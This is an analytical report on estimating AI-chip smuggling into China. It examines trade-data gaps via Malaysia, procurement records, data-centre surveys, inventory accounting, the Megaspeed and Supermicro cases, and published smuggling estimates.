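The headlines also made the growth look larger. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* compares April 2025 with 2023, when the trade was tiny. April's imports were about 575% higher than in an average month of 2024. That is still an extraordinary rise, but it is less suspicious in a country having a building boom.

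The servers had plenty of lawful uses. TrendForce (2025) reports that Microsoft planned to open three data centres in Malaysia by mid-2025 as part of a $2.2 billion investment, and that Alibaba Cloud opened its third there in July. The Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn had been assembling server racks in the southern state of Johor since 2023. Super Micro, an American server maker, had started shipping from new facilities there by the end of 2024, with capacity for up to 5,000 racks a month. Factories like these import equipment and export finished racks, so even a server that soon left Malaysia might have been part of ordinary trade.

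Taiwan's exports of computer parts to Malaysia were only $61 million that March, which is weak evidence against the factory explanation. If factories assembling servers from components had caused the jump, parts exports should have grown much more. But a plant that mounts finished servers in racks imports complete systems, so it could have caused the jump without importing many parts.

American officials worried about smuggling and asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, the country's trade minister said in an interview reported by Fortune (2025). But Chinese companies could also use chips in Malaysia without moving them. In June, Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report about Chinese engineers who had flown to Malaysia in March with hard drives full of data. They used Nvidia servers in Malaysian data centres to build AI models and planned to take the models home.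 Those servers would be in the import figures and still in Malaysia, but the figures would not show who had used them.

Taiwan's figures can't separate these cases, because they end when the servers arrive. The next place to look is trade between Malaysia and China.

### The Malaysia gap

Every lawful shipment between two countries should leave two records, one from the exporter's customs office and one from the importer's. Economists call these mirror statistics. If the importing country records far more than the exporting country, some goods may have left undeclared or falsely declared.

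Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI applied this method to servers in September 2026. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, whereas Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap of $3.2 billion.

Smuggling could easily produce this pattern. American law restricts the re-export of these chips, and Malaysia later introduced its own permit requirement, so the exporter has a reason to disguise the shipment. The importer has less reason to, because buying and selling the chips isn't illegal in China. A smuggler might therefore write "computer components" on the Malaysian form while the Chinese buyer truthfully declares servers.

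But mirror statistics almost never match, even in honest trade. Import figures usually include freight and insurance, while export figures leave them out. If these costs added 10%, Malaysia's $0.6 billion would become $0.66 billion, which closes hardly any of the gap. Shipping delays also explain little of it. Servers that left Malaysia in December 2023 and reached China in January 2024 would appear only in the Chinese figures for the period, but an average month of the trade was worth $160 million. Together these two effects might explain $0.2 billion.

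About $3 billion of servers must then have been missing from Malaysia's figures for some other reason. They may have passed through a free zone, where goods can enter and leave free of import duty. Countries differ in whether they count such goods as trade, so Malaysia's export figures could omit a lawful shipment that only passed through. But China should record a server made in Taiwan as Taiwanese even if it came through Kuala Lumpur, so transit would explain the gap only if many Chinese importers had named the last stop as the origin. The same objection applies to smuggled Taiwanese servers, unless their importers also named the last stop or the final assembly took place in Malaysia.

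Honest differences in classification could also explain the gap. An exporter might classify a rack with missing components as "parts" while the importer classifies it as a "server". Malaysian exporters might also have named Hong Kong or Singapore as the destination because they sold to a trader there. In either case, the goods would appear in Malaysia's export figures under a different code or destination, and a matching surplus there would shrink the unexplained gap. The surplus wouldn't settle whether the exports were lawful, since smugglers also declare false codes and destinations.

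The servers may have been lawful. The code also covers ordinary servers with no AI chips, and until April 2025 it was legal to send China servers containing H20s. Such servers could account for much of the $3.8 billion in the Chinese records, but they don't explain the gap between the Chinese and Malaysian records, because an exporter of lawful servers has no obvious reason to keep them out of Malaysia's records.

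Customs officers have since caught people using the methods that the smuggling explanation requires. In June 2026 they found 72 servers with advanced AI chips, worth about $13 million, in the free zone of Kuala Lumpur's airport. The paperwork described them as computer components awaiting re-export, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). On 15 October officers found another 30 servers there, worth over $12 million and declared as ordinary electronic goods. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports that the authorities linked one network to at least five cases but have not disclosed the latest shipment's destination. The seizures came after the two years in Epoch AI's comparison and total less than 1% of the gap. They make the smuggling explanation more plausible but can't be used to check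 how much was smuggled.

Epoch AI says only that the data are "consistent with" more than $3 billion of chips smuggled through Malaysia, not that smugglers moved that much. Smuggling probably explains a good part of the gap, since the effects of freight and timing are far too small and the other explanations require a lot of lawful trade to have gone unrecorded. But the $3.2 billion figure could be too high, because it may include lawful servers, or too low, because it misses smuggled chips that importers also disguised on the Chinese side.

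Taiwan shipped $11.3 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in the 16 months to April 2025. Even if the whole gap consisted of smuggled Taiwanese servers, it would equal only about 28% of those shipments, and a smaller share of the full two years' trade. Most of the servers would then have stayed in Malaysia or gone somewhere else. Attributing the entire jump to smuggling would be a large exaggeration, unless much more went to China without appearing in Chinese records.

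### Chips named in documents

C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records, trade data and company records, and counted only chips that the documents explicitly named. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions had procured at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 export shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.

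The university chips cost about $30,000 each, close to the normal price of an H100. The shipments averaged $268,000, roughly the price of one eight-chip server. A few large deals can make up most of the value in a sample this small. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that one Hong Kong importer traded $8.7 million worth of chips in a single day in March 2025, equal to about two-thirds of the value of all 50 shipments.

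Even documented shipments can have innocent explanations. Vietnam has facilities for testing chips, and a chip may make several trips for testing before it reaches a customer. Some of the expensive shipments lacked entries for weight, freight or insurance, which is suspicious but doesn't prove where the chips ended up.

These counts add up to $15.1 million, so the headline's "billions" did not come from them. The only figure of that size in C4ADS's summary is the $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed reportedly imported into Southeast Asia from 2022 to 2025. C4ADS examined who owns Megaspeed. The company's total imports do not measure how much hardware reached China.

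Other reviews of procurement records have similar limits. WireScreen, a business-intelligence firm, examined about 3,800 records and found about 500 cases in which Chinese military units sought Nvidia products between 2019 and 2025. Thubron notes in *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims* that not every attempt necessarily succeeded. The period also begins three years before the October 2022 chip controls, so some early requests may have been for chips that needed no licence.

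A winning bid is better evidence than a request but doesn't prove delivery. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) found that at least 23 Chinese companies listed as Nvidia partners had won contracts since 2022 with organisations that the United States has blacklisted for their military ties. The average contract was worth around $250,000. The records did not show that every deal included Nvidia products, although some tenders specified them by name.

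Even when chips are known to have arrived, their import date can be unknown. In a 2024 review of tenders, Reuters found ten Chinese organisations that had acquired advanced Nvidia chips in the months after the November 2023 restrictions. It could not determine whether the sellers had sold stock from before the rules changed, according to The Straits Times' *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro and Dell servers*. Chips from that older stock would have entered China lawfully.

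A more recent purchase is harder to explain that way. Northwestern Polytechnical University, on the US trade blacklist since 2001, bought two H200s in October 2026 for about $123,000, according to Financial Express' *China military-linked university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist*. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China did not lift the separate restrictions on blacklisted buyers. The record doesn't show how the supplier obtained the chips or that anyone broke the rules. The university also signed five contracts to rent computing power, but adding these to its purchases would mix chips it owns with chips it only uses.

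### Why the count is small and the gap is large

Epoch AI's gap is more than 200 times the value of everything C4ADS counted. Both figures can be right because a shipment must meet very different conditions to be included in each.

Suppose smugglers send 1,000 servers from Malaysia to China. They declare 995 as computer components and the other five as servers, naming the Nvidia chip. In China, importers declare 800 as servers, including those five, and disguise the other 200. A search for chip names finds only the five. Mirror statistics show 800 servers arriving and five leaving, a gap of 795. If 300 lawful servers also passed through a free zone and only China recorded them, the gap would grow to 1,095, more than the number smuggled.

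C4ADS's university count covers only about six months of government records. Its search could also miss purchases by private technology companies, which run most of China's large AI data centres, because they don't have to publish tenders. C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the number of diverted chips.

The Malaysia gap is broader but still covers only one route. At about $34,000 for an H100 and its share of a server, $3.2 billion would buy around 94,000 chips, a seventh of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. Smugglers charge more than that, so the same money would buy fewer chips. Adding C4ADS's figures to the gap risks double counting, because a server smuggled through Malaysia could appear in the gap, in C4ADS's list of shipments and, after a dealer sold it to a university, in C4ADS's procurement count.

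## Site surveys and inventory checks

Most servers no longer appear in trade records after they reach the importer. Tracing them further means looking at data centres. Researchers can build a rough picture of a whole country from outside, using news reports, permits and satellite images. An inspector who goes inside can count one company's chips far more exactly.

### Counting data centres from outside

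*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) surveys large AI computing sites using public sources. It includes a site if its AI chips were on a single campus and had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system at the time. In March 2025, a new site needed about 2,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) to qualify.

The researchers searched Google for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster", covering 2019 to early 2025 in twelve-day periods, and then searched country by country. A language model extracted site names and chip counts from the more than 20,000 web pages they found. After removing duplicates, the researchers checked the remaining possible sites, about 2,500, by hand. They also used company announcements and existing lists such as the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers that owners enter voluntarily.

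The dataset has 825 entries, but the country totals include only 470 of them. Of the rest, 113 were still at the planning stage, 92 were possible duplicates, and most of the others were too small. Counting every entry as a working site would overstate the number by three-quarters.

Electricity offers another way to judge a site's size. The researchers had owners' power figures for only 15% of sites and estimated the rest:

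peak power = number of chips × rated power per chip × 2.03 × PUE

The factor of 2.03 covers the other equipment in and between the servers. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the building's total power divided by the power its computing equipment uses, so it accounts for cooling and electrical losses. The researchers put PUE at 1.10 for 2025. That year, xAI's Colossus had 200,000 H100s and H200s rated at 700 watts each. Those chips alone need 140 megawatts (MW), and the total with everything else is about 313 MW.

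An analyst who knows only a site's power supply can use the formula in reverse to estimate the number of chips. The estimate is an upper limit because part of the building may be empty, and it depends on correctly guessing which chip the site uses.

### Unrecorded sites

The survey captured an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI computing capacity. It recorded 850,000 H100e in the United States and 110,000 in China as of March 2025, so the real figures were probably five to ten times as high. That would leave between 440,000 and 990,000 H100e outside the dataset in China, and at least 3.4 million in the United States. The gap for China is therefore not, by itself, evidence that China is hiding computing power.

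Pilz and colleagues calculated the dataset's coverage by comparing it with outside estimates of how many chips companies had made or bought. Dividing the recorded total by that coverage mostly reproduces those estimates, so the scaled-up figure is not an independent estimate.

The survey's gaps depend more on how much companies publicise their chips than on whether the chips are legal. The survey found 43% of the H100s that press reports attributed to Meta, less than 5% of Google's, and none of Apple's 180,000. It also found only about 2,000 of the 1.2 million or more chips that Nvidia had designed for China, even though Chinese companies could buy nearly all of them without a licence at the time. The researchers left out about 30,000 H20s that DeepSeek probably owned because they could not tell whether the chips were all in one place.

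Companies keep quiet about sites so that competitors can't judge their position, or announce only the largest ones. Chinese owners have another reason for silence, whether their chips were smuggled or bought lawfully, because publicity has led to American sanctions. Searches also miss announcements in languages other than English and Chinese. Calling a site secret therefore requires evidence that its owner tried to conceal it, beyond its absence from the dataset.

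The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data* (February 2026) uses a later version of the same data and describes its Chinese figures as lower-bound estimates because they include only verified systems. It gives no Chinese figures for the first half of 2025 and omits China from its chart of planned capacity because too little information is available. These gaps in the data do not mean that China had stopped building.

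Later versions of a survey can also revise figures for earlier dates. Pilz and colleagues recorded 146 quintillion operations per second in China at the end of 2024, while the Federal Reserve's table shows 349 quintillion for December 2024. The two may have selected systems differently, but much of the gap probably comes from sites that analysts found later. Both figures describe the same month, so the gap does not represent new construction.

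### Huawei's Horinger site

Satellite images can reveal a site whose owner publishes little. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as an independent check, because permits and company publications are not enough by themselves.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, applies this method to a Huawei campus in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia. It estimates that the campus has 81,000 H100e and 170 MW of power for computing equipment. The analysts look for finished buildings and signs that the cooling is running, such as water vapour above the towers or the coloured streaks that spinning fans leave in an image. For one building, they noted cars parked outside. They concluded that three buildings were operating by August 2026. They do not count the northern part of the campus, which has too little cooling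 for AI chips.

The cooling equipment indicates how much power a building's computers could use. The analysts multiply that capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area, and then estimate which Huawei chips are inside. The same method would give about 107,000 H100e if every rack on the campus were in use, and about 53,000 if only half were. Assuming a different chip changes the estimate by a similar amount. By Pilz and colleagues' formula, 170 MW of computing power would run about 120,000 H100s, because an H100 uses less electricity than Huawei's chips for the same computing.

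The dates are approximate too. Epoch AI raised its estimate from 41,000 to 81,000 H100e as of 18 August because images from that month showed the third building in operation, but the building could have started weeks earlier. The timeline's entry of 104,000 H100e for 22 December 2026 was a forecast. Epoch AI based it on a local announcement that a fourth building was complete in September and allowed three months to install the servers.

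Satellite images cannot show a chip's serial number or whether it was exported under licence. Epoch AI believes that Horinger contains Huawei's own chips, which don't need to be smuggled into China, but its cooling towers would look much the same if it held smuggled Nvidia servers. Such images can improve an estimate of China's total computing power, but they are of little help in estimating how much of it is illicit.

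### The inventory equation

Inspectors who can get inside compare what they find with the owner's books:

inventory difference = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock

The first three terms give the number of chips that should be there, and the closing stock is the number that inspectors physically count. Suppose a company starts the year with 1,000 chips, receives 500 and sends 300 to other sites. It should have 1,200. If the inspectors count 1,150, the inventory difference is 50.

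A thief could have taken all 50 chips, but mistakes in any of the four terms could also explain the gap. Perhaps the books list a delivery of 20 chips twice, nobody recorded 15 chips that went back for repair, and the inspectors overlooked a crate of 10. These mistakes account for 45 chips, leaving five unexplained.

Mistakes can also hide a loss. If the company had forgotten to record a delivery of 50 chips, its books would show 1,150. The inspectors would also count 1,150 and find no difference, even though 50 chips were missing.

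If the errors are random and independent, the typical error in the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares. Typical errors of 20, 30, 10 and 40 chips in the four terms give √(400 + 900 + 100 + 1,600), or about 55 chips, so a difference of 50 would be unremarkable. Errors that always point the same way do not average out, and over many years they can add up to a very large difference.

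### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors have used this equation for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, calls the result "material unaccounted for". Its safeguards glossary defines this as the book inventory minus the physical inventory, whatever the cause of the difference.

The IAEA expects some material to be unaccounted for in plants that process powders and liquids, because measurements are imprecise and material sticks to the equipment. It expects none where the material comes in countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies. If the count of such items differs from the records, something is wrong, possibly only in the records, and inspectors should find out what.

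US plutonium accounts show how large an inventory difference can become without theft. In 1996 the US Department of Energy reported that the government had produced or acquired 111.4 tonnes of plutonium since 1944 and still had 99.5 tonnes. Weapons tests, waste and other known removals explained most of the rest, but 2.8 tonnes remained as an inventory difference. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough to make a bomb, so a reader could mistake the difference for 350 bombs' worth of missing plutonium.

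The department instead attributed the difference to causes such as overestimates of reactor production, plutonium stuck in pipes, poor measurements of waste, and bookkeeping errors. Revised accounts in 2012 lowered it from 2.8 to 2.4 tonnes. The 2.8 tonnes was never an estimate of stolen plutonium, but the accounts can't rule out a small theft, since 8 kilograms would make no visible difference to a figure that large.

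Chips are countable items, like fuel assemblies, so measurement error cannot explain thousands of missing servers. A large gap in a chip inventory therefore deserves more suspicion than the same percentage gap at a plutonium plant, though it can still come from bad records.

### The Megaspeed gap

The figures for Megaspeed, the Singapore-based cloud company, fit the equation as follows:

| Term | Nvidia chips | Basis | Possible problem |
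|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 0 | Megaspeed's launch in 2023 | Probably none |
| Receipts | At least 136,000 | Customs records to November 2025 | Duplicates, different units, imports the records missed |
| Removals | Unknown, treated as 0 | No public record | Returns, resales, moves to other countries |
| Closing stock | About 86,000 | Nvidia's site checks in 2025 | Places not checked, later deliveries |
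| Difference | About 50,000 | | |

Bloomberg took the import figure from Malaysian and Indonesian records compiled by the firm Big Trade Data, according to Crypto News Navigator. Subtracting Nvidia's site count from that figure combines records that different organisations made for different purposes, and does not account for removals.

Diversion to China is one plausible explanation. Epoch AI thinks most of the missing chips are Blackwells, which Chinese buyers want and could not lawfully import. It estimates that the 50,000 chips are worth about $1.7 billion and have about 111,000 H100e of computing power.

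Some of the chips may have been waiting for installation. US officials had found export-controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre, according to a press investigation relayed in an October 2025 letter from Senator Cotton's office. Tom's Hardware reported that Bloomberg had also noticed Megaspeed importing more hardware than it seemed to need for its declared data-centre capacity.

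A rough calculation supports Bloomberg's observation. Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026) reports that Bridge Data Centres had reserved 68.4 MW for Megaspeed at what was by far Megaspeed's largest site. That could power about 48,000 H100s, or fewer Blackwells, if all of it went to computing equipment. All 136,000 chips would have needed at least 190 MW. Unless the smaller sites together had much more power, many of the chips must have been idle or somewhere else, which is as consistent with storage in a warehouse as with smuggling.

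Timing could explain another part. Nvidia says it cut Megaspeed off in 2025, but Bloomberg found later imports worth $787 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). At the average value of Megaspeed's imports, about $34,000 per chip, that is around 23,000 chips. Any that arrived between Nvidia's last check and the end of November would be in the receipts but not in the closing stock. The number of such chips is probably much smaller than 23,000, because Nvidia was still checking sites that autumn and some of the later imports may fall outside the 136,000.

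The two records may also use different units, since Nvidia has sometimes counted each Blackwell chip as two. If 68,000 of the 136,000 chips in the customs figure were really 34,000 chips counted twice, the true number of imports would be 102,000 and the gap would be 16,000. There is no evidence that this happened, but anyone checking the figure would need to rule it out.

Renting chips to Chinese companies does not explain the gap, because an inspector in Malaysia would still count a server that Alibaba rents there. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) distinguishes Megaspeed's rentals to Chinese customers from the suspicion that it also smuggled chips.

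### What has emerged since

Nvidia said in December 2025 that its own review had found no evidence of diversion, and Megaspeed denied any illegal transfers, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. Nvidia's statement carries some weight because its staff had visited the sites, but it does not show that they located the other 50,000 chips.

Even some of the 86,000 chips Nvidia counted may have moved since. Bridge Data Centres told its lenders in February 2026 that another company had taken over all of Megaspeed's capacity at the Malaysian site. Free Malaysia Today asked what would happen to the many servers Nvidia had seen there the previous autumn, and Nvidia declined to say whether it had visited recently.

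In November 2026 the US Commerce and Justice Departments described their investigation of Megaspeed, which began in 2024. American and Singaporean officials had visited the company to check how it was using the chips, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. The departments promised to act against "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", but did not say that a crime took place. They also disclosed that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. The New York Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, kept receiving large shipments for another eight months, and Nvidia replied that it had the Commerce Department's permission, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*.

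CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* reports that Singapore's police are examining whether servers sent through Singapore to Malaysia then went somewhere else, contrary to what the companies had declared. The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* reports that Malaysia is also checking for re-exports. Its trade ministry said on 13 November that it had never cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix and that its routine visits to data centres did not amount to clearance. The ministry announced no finding of wrongdoing.

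Later that month the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist, and Bloomberg traced Blackwell hardware to Shanghai data centres linked to Megaspeed's founder. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia Pares Gains As Report Traces Shipment Of Restricted AI Blackwell Chips* (2026) relays the report. One Chinese company had pledged a GB300 rack as security for a loan, and another had listed a GB200 server in a financing deal. Bloomberg had no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted hardware to the site, and it was unclear whether the US had authorised the equipment. Even if the GB300 rack came from Megaspeed, its 72 chips would be about 0.14% of the gap.

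In December Reuters described internal Megaspeed records of contracts worth $13.3 billion, according to Dnews' *Αποκάλυψη Reuters*. The contracts include loans, data-centre leases and customers' deposits as well as equipment orders, so the $8.7 billion difference between their value and the $4.6 billion of known imports is not a measure of missing hardware. Two of the largest entries, a $2.12 billion deposit for 615 systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440, both amend an existing agreement with an Alibaba subsidiary. The price per system is nearly the same in both, so they may partly cover the same machines. The records do not show that any hardware reached China.

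Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to make a complete inventory of its chips. A reliable count would update the 86,000 figure, but the firm would also need records of every chip that arrived or left after Nvidia's checks. Otherwise nobody could tell which missing chips had been in a warehouse in 2025 and which had already left.

### Registers, inspections and location checks

Bloomberg traced the GB300 rack to its Taiwanese manufacturer, Gigabyte, by looking up its serial number in a public warranty database. A chip register would allow the same kind of search for every chip by recording its serial number, owner, location and transfers.

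Checking serial numbers can reveal missing chips that a count would not. If a company should have 100 chips at a site and inspectors find 100, but ten of the serial numbers belong to another site, the inventory difference is zero even though ten of the chips that belong there are missing and need to be found. A register would also supply the removals missing from the Megaspeed calculation. Malaysia has part of such a record because, since July 2025, companies have needed a permit to export high-performance American AI chips, though not to import them.

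With a register, inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of counting them all. If the register listed all 136,000 chips Megaspeed imported and 50,000 had left its sites, an inspector who asked to see ten at random would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one missing. Ruling out small losses takes a larger sample. If 300 random chips were all present, the inspector could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the registered chips were missing. Regular visits would also narrow down when a chip disappeared, and its paperwork could then show whether the company had returned it, sold it lawfully or diverted it.

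A chip's location can be checked remotely between site visits. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip sends back a reply that only it could have produced. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 500 kilometres away. It could be in southern Malaysia but not in Shenzhen, because a round trip to Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds.

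A slow reply is weaker evidence because ordinary networks add delays. A chip in a box does not reply at all. Any chip that does not reply would be unaccounted for, which is a reason to send an inspector. A location check also does not show who is using a chip, so it cannot detect a rental that breaches the November 2026 rule.

Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make such checks compulsory. As introduced, the bill requires export-controlled chips to have a way of verifying their location within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Exporters would have to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security if they learned that a chip had gone somewhere it should not have, and the agency could keep a record of where exported chips are and who uses them. In September 2026, C4ADS was still calling for meaningful checks on buyers after a sale. A requirement that covered only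 new chips would not help find the ones Megaspeed had already imported, unless Nvidia could add the check to them through software.

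## Estimates of smuggled chips built from known cases

There is no register of AI chips, so any estimate of the total number smuggled has to start from the cases that prosecutors and journalists have found, then allow for the ones they have missed. Three published estimates do this for China. Their central figures range from 140,000 chips to 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), but much of that spread comes from differences in the periods they cover and the units they use. Their estimates for 2024, the only year all three cover, are fairly close.

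### Three related estimates

Grunewald and Fist made the earliest of the three estimates in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. In October 2023, the two researchers had given even odds that the number for 2024 would exceed 12,500.

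The researchers use a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain input from a range they consider plausible, calculates the result, and repeats this many thousands of times. The median is the middle result, and the 90% interval is the range that holds the central 90% of the results.

The two main inputs are the number of sellers in China (38 to 150) and the number of chips each sells per month (17 to 1,000). Near the middle of both ranges, 75 sellers with about 1,565 chips a year each would sell 118,000 chips a year, close to the published median. The lowest values together give fewer than 8,000 chips a year, and the highest give 1.8 million.

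Sales per seller is the weaker input. Grunewald and Fist's own tally of press reports gives an average of about 200 chips per seller per year. At that rate, 75 sellers would account for 15,000 chips. They use this average as the low end of their range because journalists had also heard of single deals for 2,000 to 4,800 chips, and because the largest sellers may avoid journalists. That judgement may well be right, but most of the 140,000-chip estimate depends on it.

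They also considered cloud companies that buy chips in bulk in South and Southeast Asia and divert some of them, but gave only a 20% chance that this had been a major channel in 2024. That estimate now looks low, because most of the chips in later allegations went to bulk buyers.

ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100e adds Grunewald and Fist's CNAS estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024 to 312,000 H100e for 2025 from a similar simulation. This counts each 2024 chip as one H100e, but they assume that about a third of those chips were A100s, which are much slower than H100s. Epoch AI converts the 2024 estimate to about 103,000 H100e, which would reduce ChinaTalk's total to about 415,000 H100e.

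The bounds of ChinaTalk's interval are also sums. The lower bound of 193,500 is 17,500 for 2024 plus 176,000 for 2025, and the upper bound is the sum of the two yearly upper bounds. Adding the bounds this way is correct only if a low figure for one year always goes with a low figure for the other. Otherwise the errors partly cancel out, and the true interval is narrower.

Epoch AI's estimate is the most recent and the most detailed of the three.

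| | Grunewald and Fist | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | June 2025 | Spring 2026 | 29 April 2026 |
| Period | 2024 | To the end of 2025 | To the end of 2025 |
| Method | Mainly sellers × chips per seller | The 140,000 for 2024 plus a simulation for 2025 | Known cases scaled up, blended with sellers × chips per seller |
| Median | 140,000 chips | 452,000 H100e | 660,000 H100e |
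| 90% interval | 17,000–772,000 chips | 194,000–1.3 million H100e | 290,000–1.6 million H100e |
| 2024 alone | 103,000 H100e | 140,000 H100e | 159,000 H100e |
| 2025 alone | Not covered | 312,000 H100e | 480,000 H100e |

Epoch AI dates ChinaTalk's estimate to April 2025. The year must be a slip, since the estimate uses an indictment from March 2026.

The three medians for 2024 are close, given how wide the intervals are, but the estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from Grunewald and Fist, and Epoch AI used their ranges for the number of sellers and sales per seller. All three also rely on the same few investigations by newspapers and the technology site The Information. If the dealers who talked to those reporters exaggerated their sales, all three estimates are too high. The main new evidence in Epoch AI's model comes from court cases, most of which became public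 after the CNAS paper.

### The known cases

Epoch AI lists twelve cases of alleged diversion from 2024 and 2025, totaling about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two of them make up almost 90% of the computing power. One is the prosecution of three people linked to the American server maker Supermicro (about 141,000 H100e), and the other is the gap in Megaspeed's inventory (about 111,000). The remaining ten cases total fewer than 30,000 H100e and range from six chips carried by a college student to 10,000 linked to the company Aperia.

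The evidence for these cases ranges from Megaspeed, where nobody has established that any chips reached China, to Hao Global, a Texas company whose owner pleaded guilty. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that the authorities seized some of the chips and stopped about $100 million worth from leaving the country. Epoch AI therefore counts only the 1,776 chips believed, based on the plea deal, to have reached China. At $30,000 each, they would be worth about $53 million. At the same price, the $160 million in the headline would buy about 5,300 chips, three times as many.

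When the evidence is a dollar amount, the estimate also depends on the assumed price per chip. The Financial Times reported that dealers had brought over $1 billion worth of restricted chips into China between April and July 2025. Epoch AI converts this to about 24,000 chips, using a high price per chip because Chinese buyers pay well above the manufacturer's price. At the lower price Epoch AI uses for the Supermicro case, the same $1 billion would be 32,000 chips.

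Epoch AI leaves that billion out of its list of diverted chips and uses it as evidence about resale inside China. The Financial Times often mentioned Supermicro servers, and prosecutors allege large deliveries of them in the same months, so adding the two figures would probably count some machines twice. The gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade records could include some of the same machines too.

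### What is alleged and proven in the Supermicro case

On 19 March 2026 prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against three men for conspiring to divert servers to China (US Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). Wally Liaw co-founded Supermicro, Steven Chang managed sales at its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun worked for it as a contractor. Supermicro is not a defendant, as it noted the same day in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

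The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* reports that, according to prosecutors, one company in Southeast Asia bought $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. News reports usually call the case a $2.5 billion smuggling scheme, but that figure covers all the servers the company bought, not just those sent to China. The indictment gives a value for deliveries to China only for a few weeks in April and May 2025, when at least $510 million worth allegedly went there. It also alleges that most of the company's servers ended up in China, which would mean more than $1.25 billion worth over the two years.

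| Part of the allegation | Value | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Servers the company bought | $2.5 billion | 141,000 |
| "Most" of them diverted to China | More than $1.25 billion | More than 70,000 |
| Deliveries in April and May 2025 | At least $510 million | 29,000 |

The last two conversions assume the chip mix that Epoch AI uses for the whole $2.5 billion. If the spring 2025 deliveries were mainly the newer Blackwell chips, 29,000 is too low.

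Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and to smuggle goods. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his plea was part of a deal with prosecutors. The court plans to sentence him in September 2027.

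Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer revealed that a grand jury had demanded documents from Supermicro, which might help the defence (Rubenfeld (2026), *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). Chang remains a fugitive.

The evidence for a conspiracy is much stronger than it was in March because one of the accused has admitted his part in it. His plea does not prove the charges against the other two, and a conspiracy conviction does not require prosecutors to show how many servers got through. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* relays a claim that the servers went to Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

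Supermicro's board also investigated and found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme or that the company had sold restricted products to banned customers (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*). Even if both findings are correct, large-scale diversion could still have occurred, because diversion starts with a lawful sale.

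### Scaling up for undetected cases

The detection rate is the share of illicit transfers that ever becomes known to authorities or journalists. If investigators detect a quarter of all smuggled chips, the true total is four times what they have found:

total smuggled = chips smuggled in known cases ÷ detection rate

Epoch AI uses a central rate of about 25%. Dividing the 282,000 H100e in the twelve cases by this rate gives 1.13 million H100e, more than twice the 530,000 that Epoch AI's case-based model produces. The result of the division is too high because it treats every allegation as true and multiplies even the doubtful ones by four. If all of Megaspeed's missing chips turned out to be in warehouses, the division would have counted 111,000 H100e of stored chips as 444,000 H100e of smuggled chips.

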